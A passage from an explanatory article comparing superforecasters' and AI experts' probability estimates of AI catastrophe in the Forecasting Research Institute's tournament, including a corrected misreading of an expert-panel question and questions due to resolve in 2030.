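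This gives $0.38\% / 0.097$, or about 3.9%, for the median superforecaster and about 12% for the median AI expert. Most of the gap between the groups would remain, because they disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be as well as how soon it would arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether accuracy on the short-run questions was related to estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. These results therefore don't show that forecasting skill makes either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones more credible.

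The institute now also questions a regular panel of AI experts, whose answers need careful reading. A report on the panel at first gave 23% as the probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. The panelists had been asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030. A forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate might still answer 23% if she expected that share of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error.

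More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as humans at most mental work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have better predicted how fast AI would progress. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100 and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, so its early arrival would not by itself answer their main objections.
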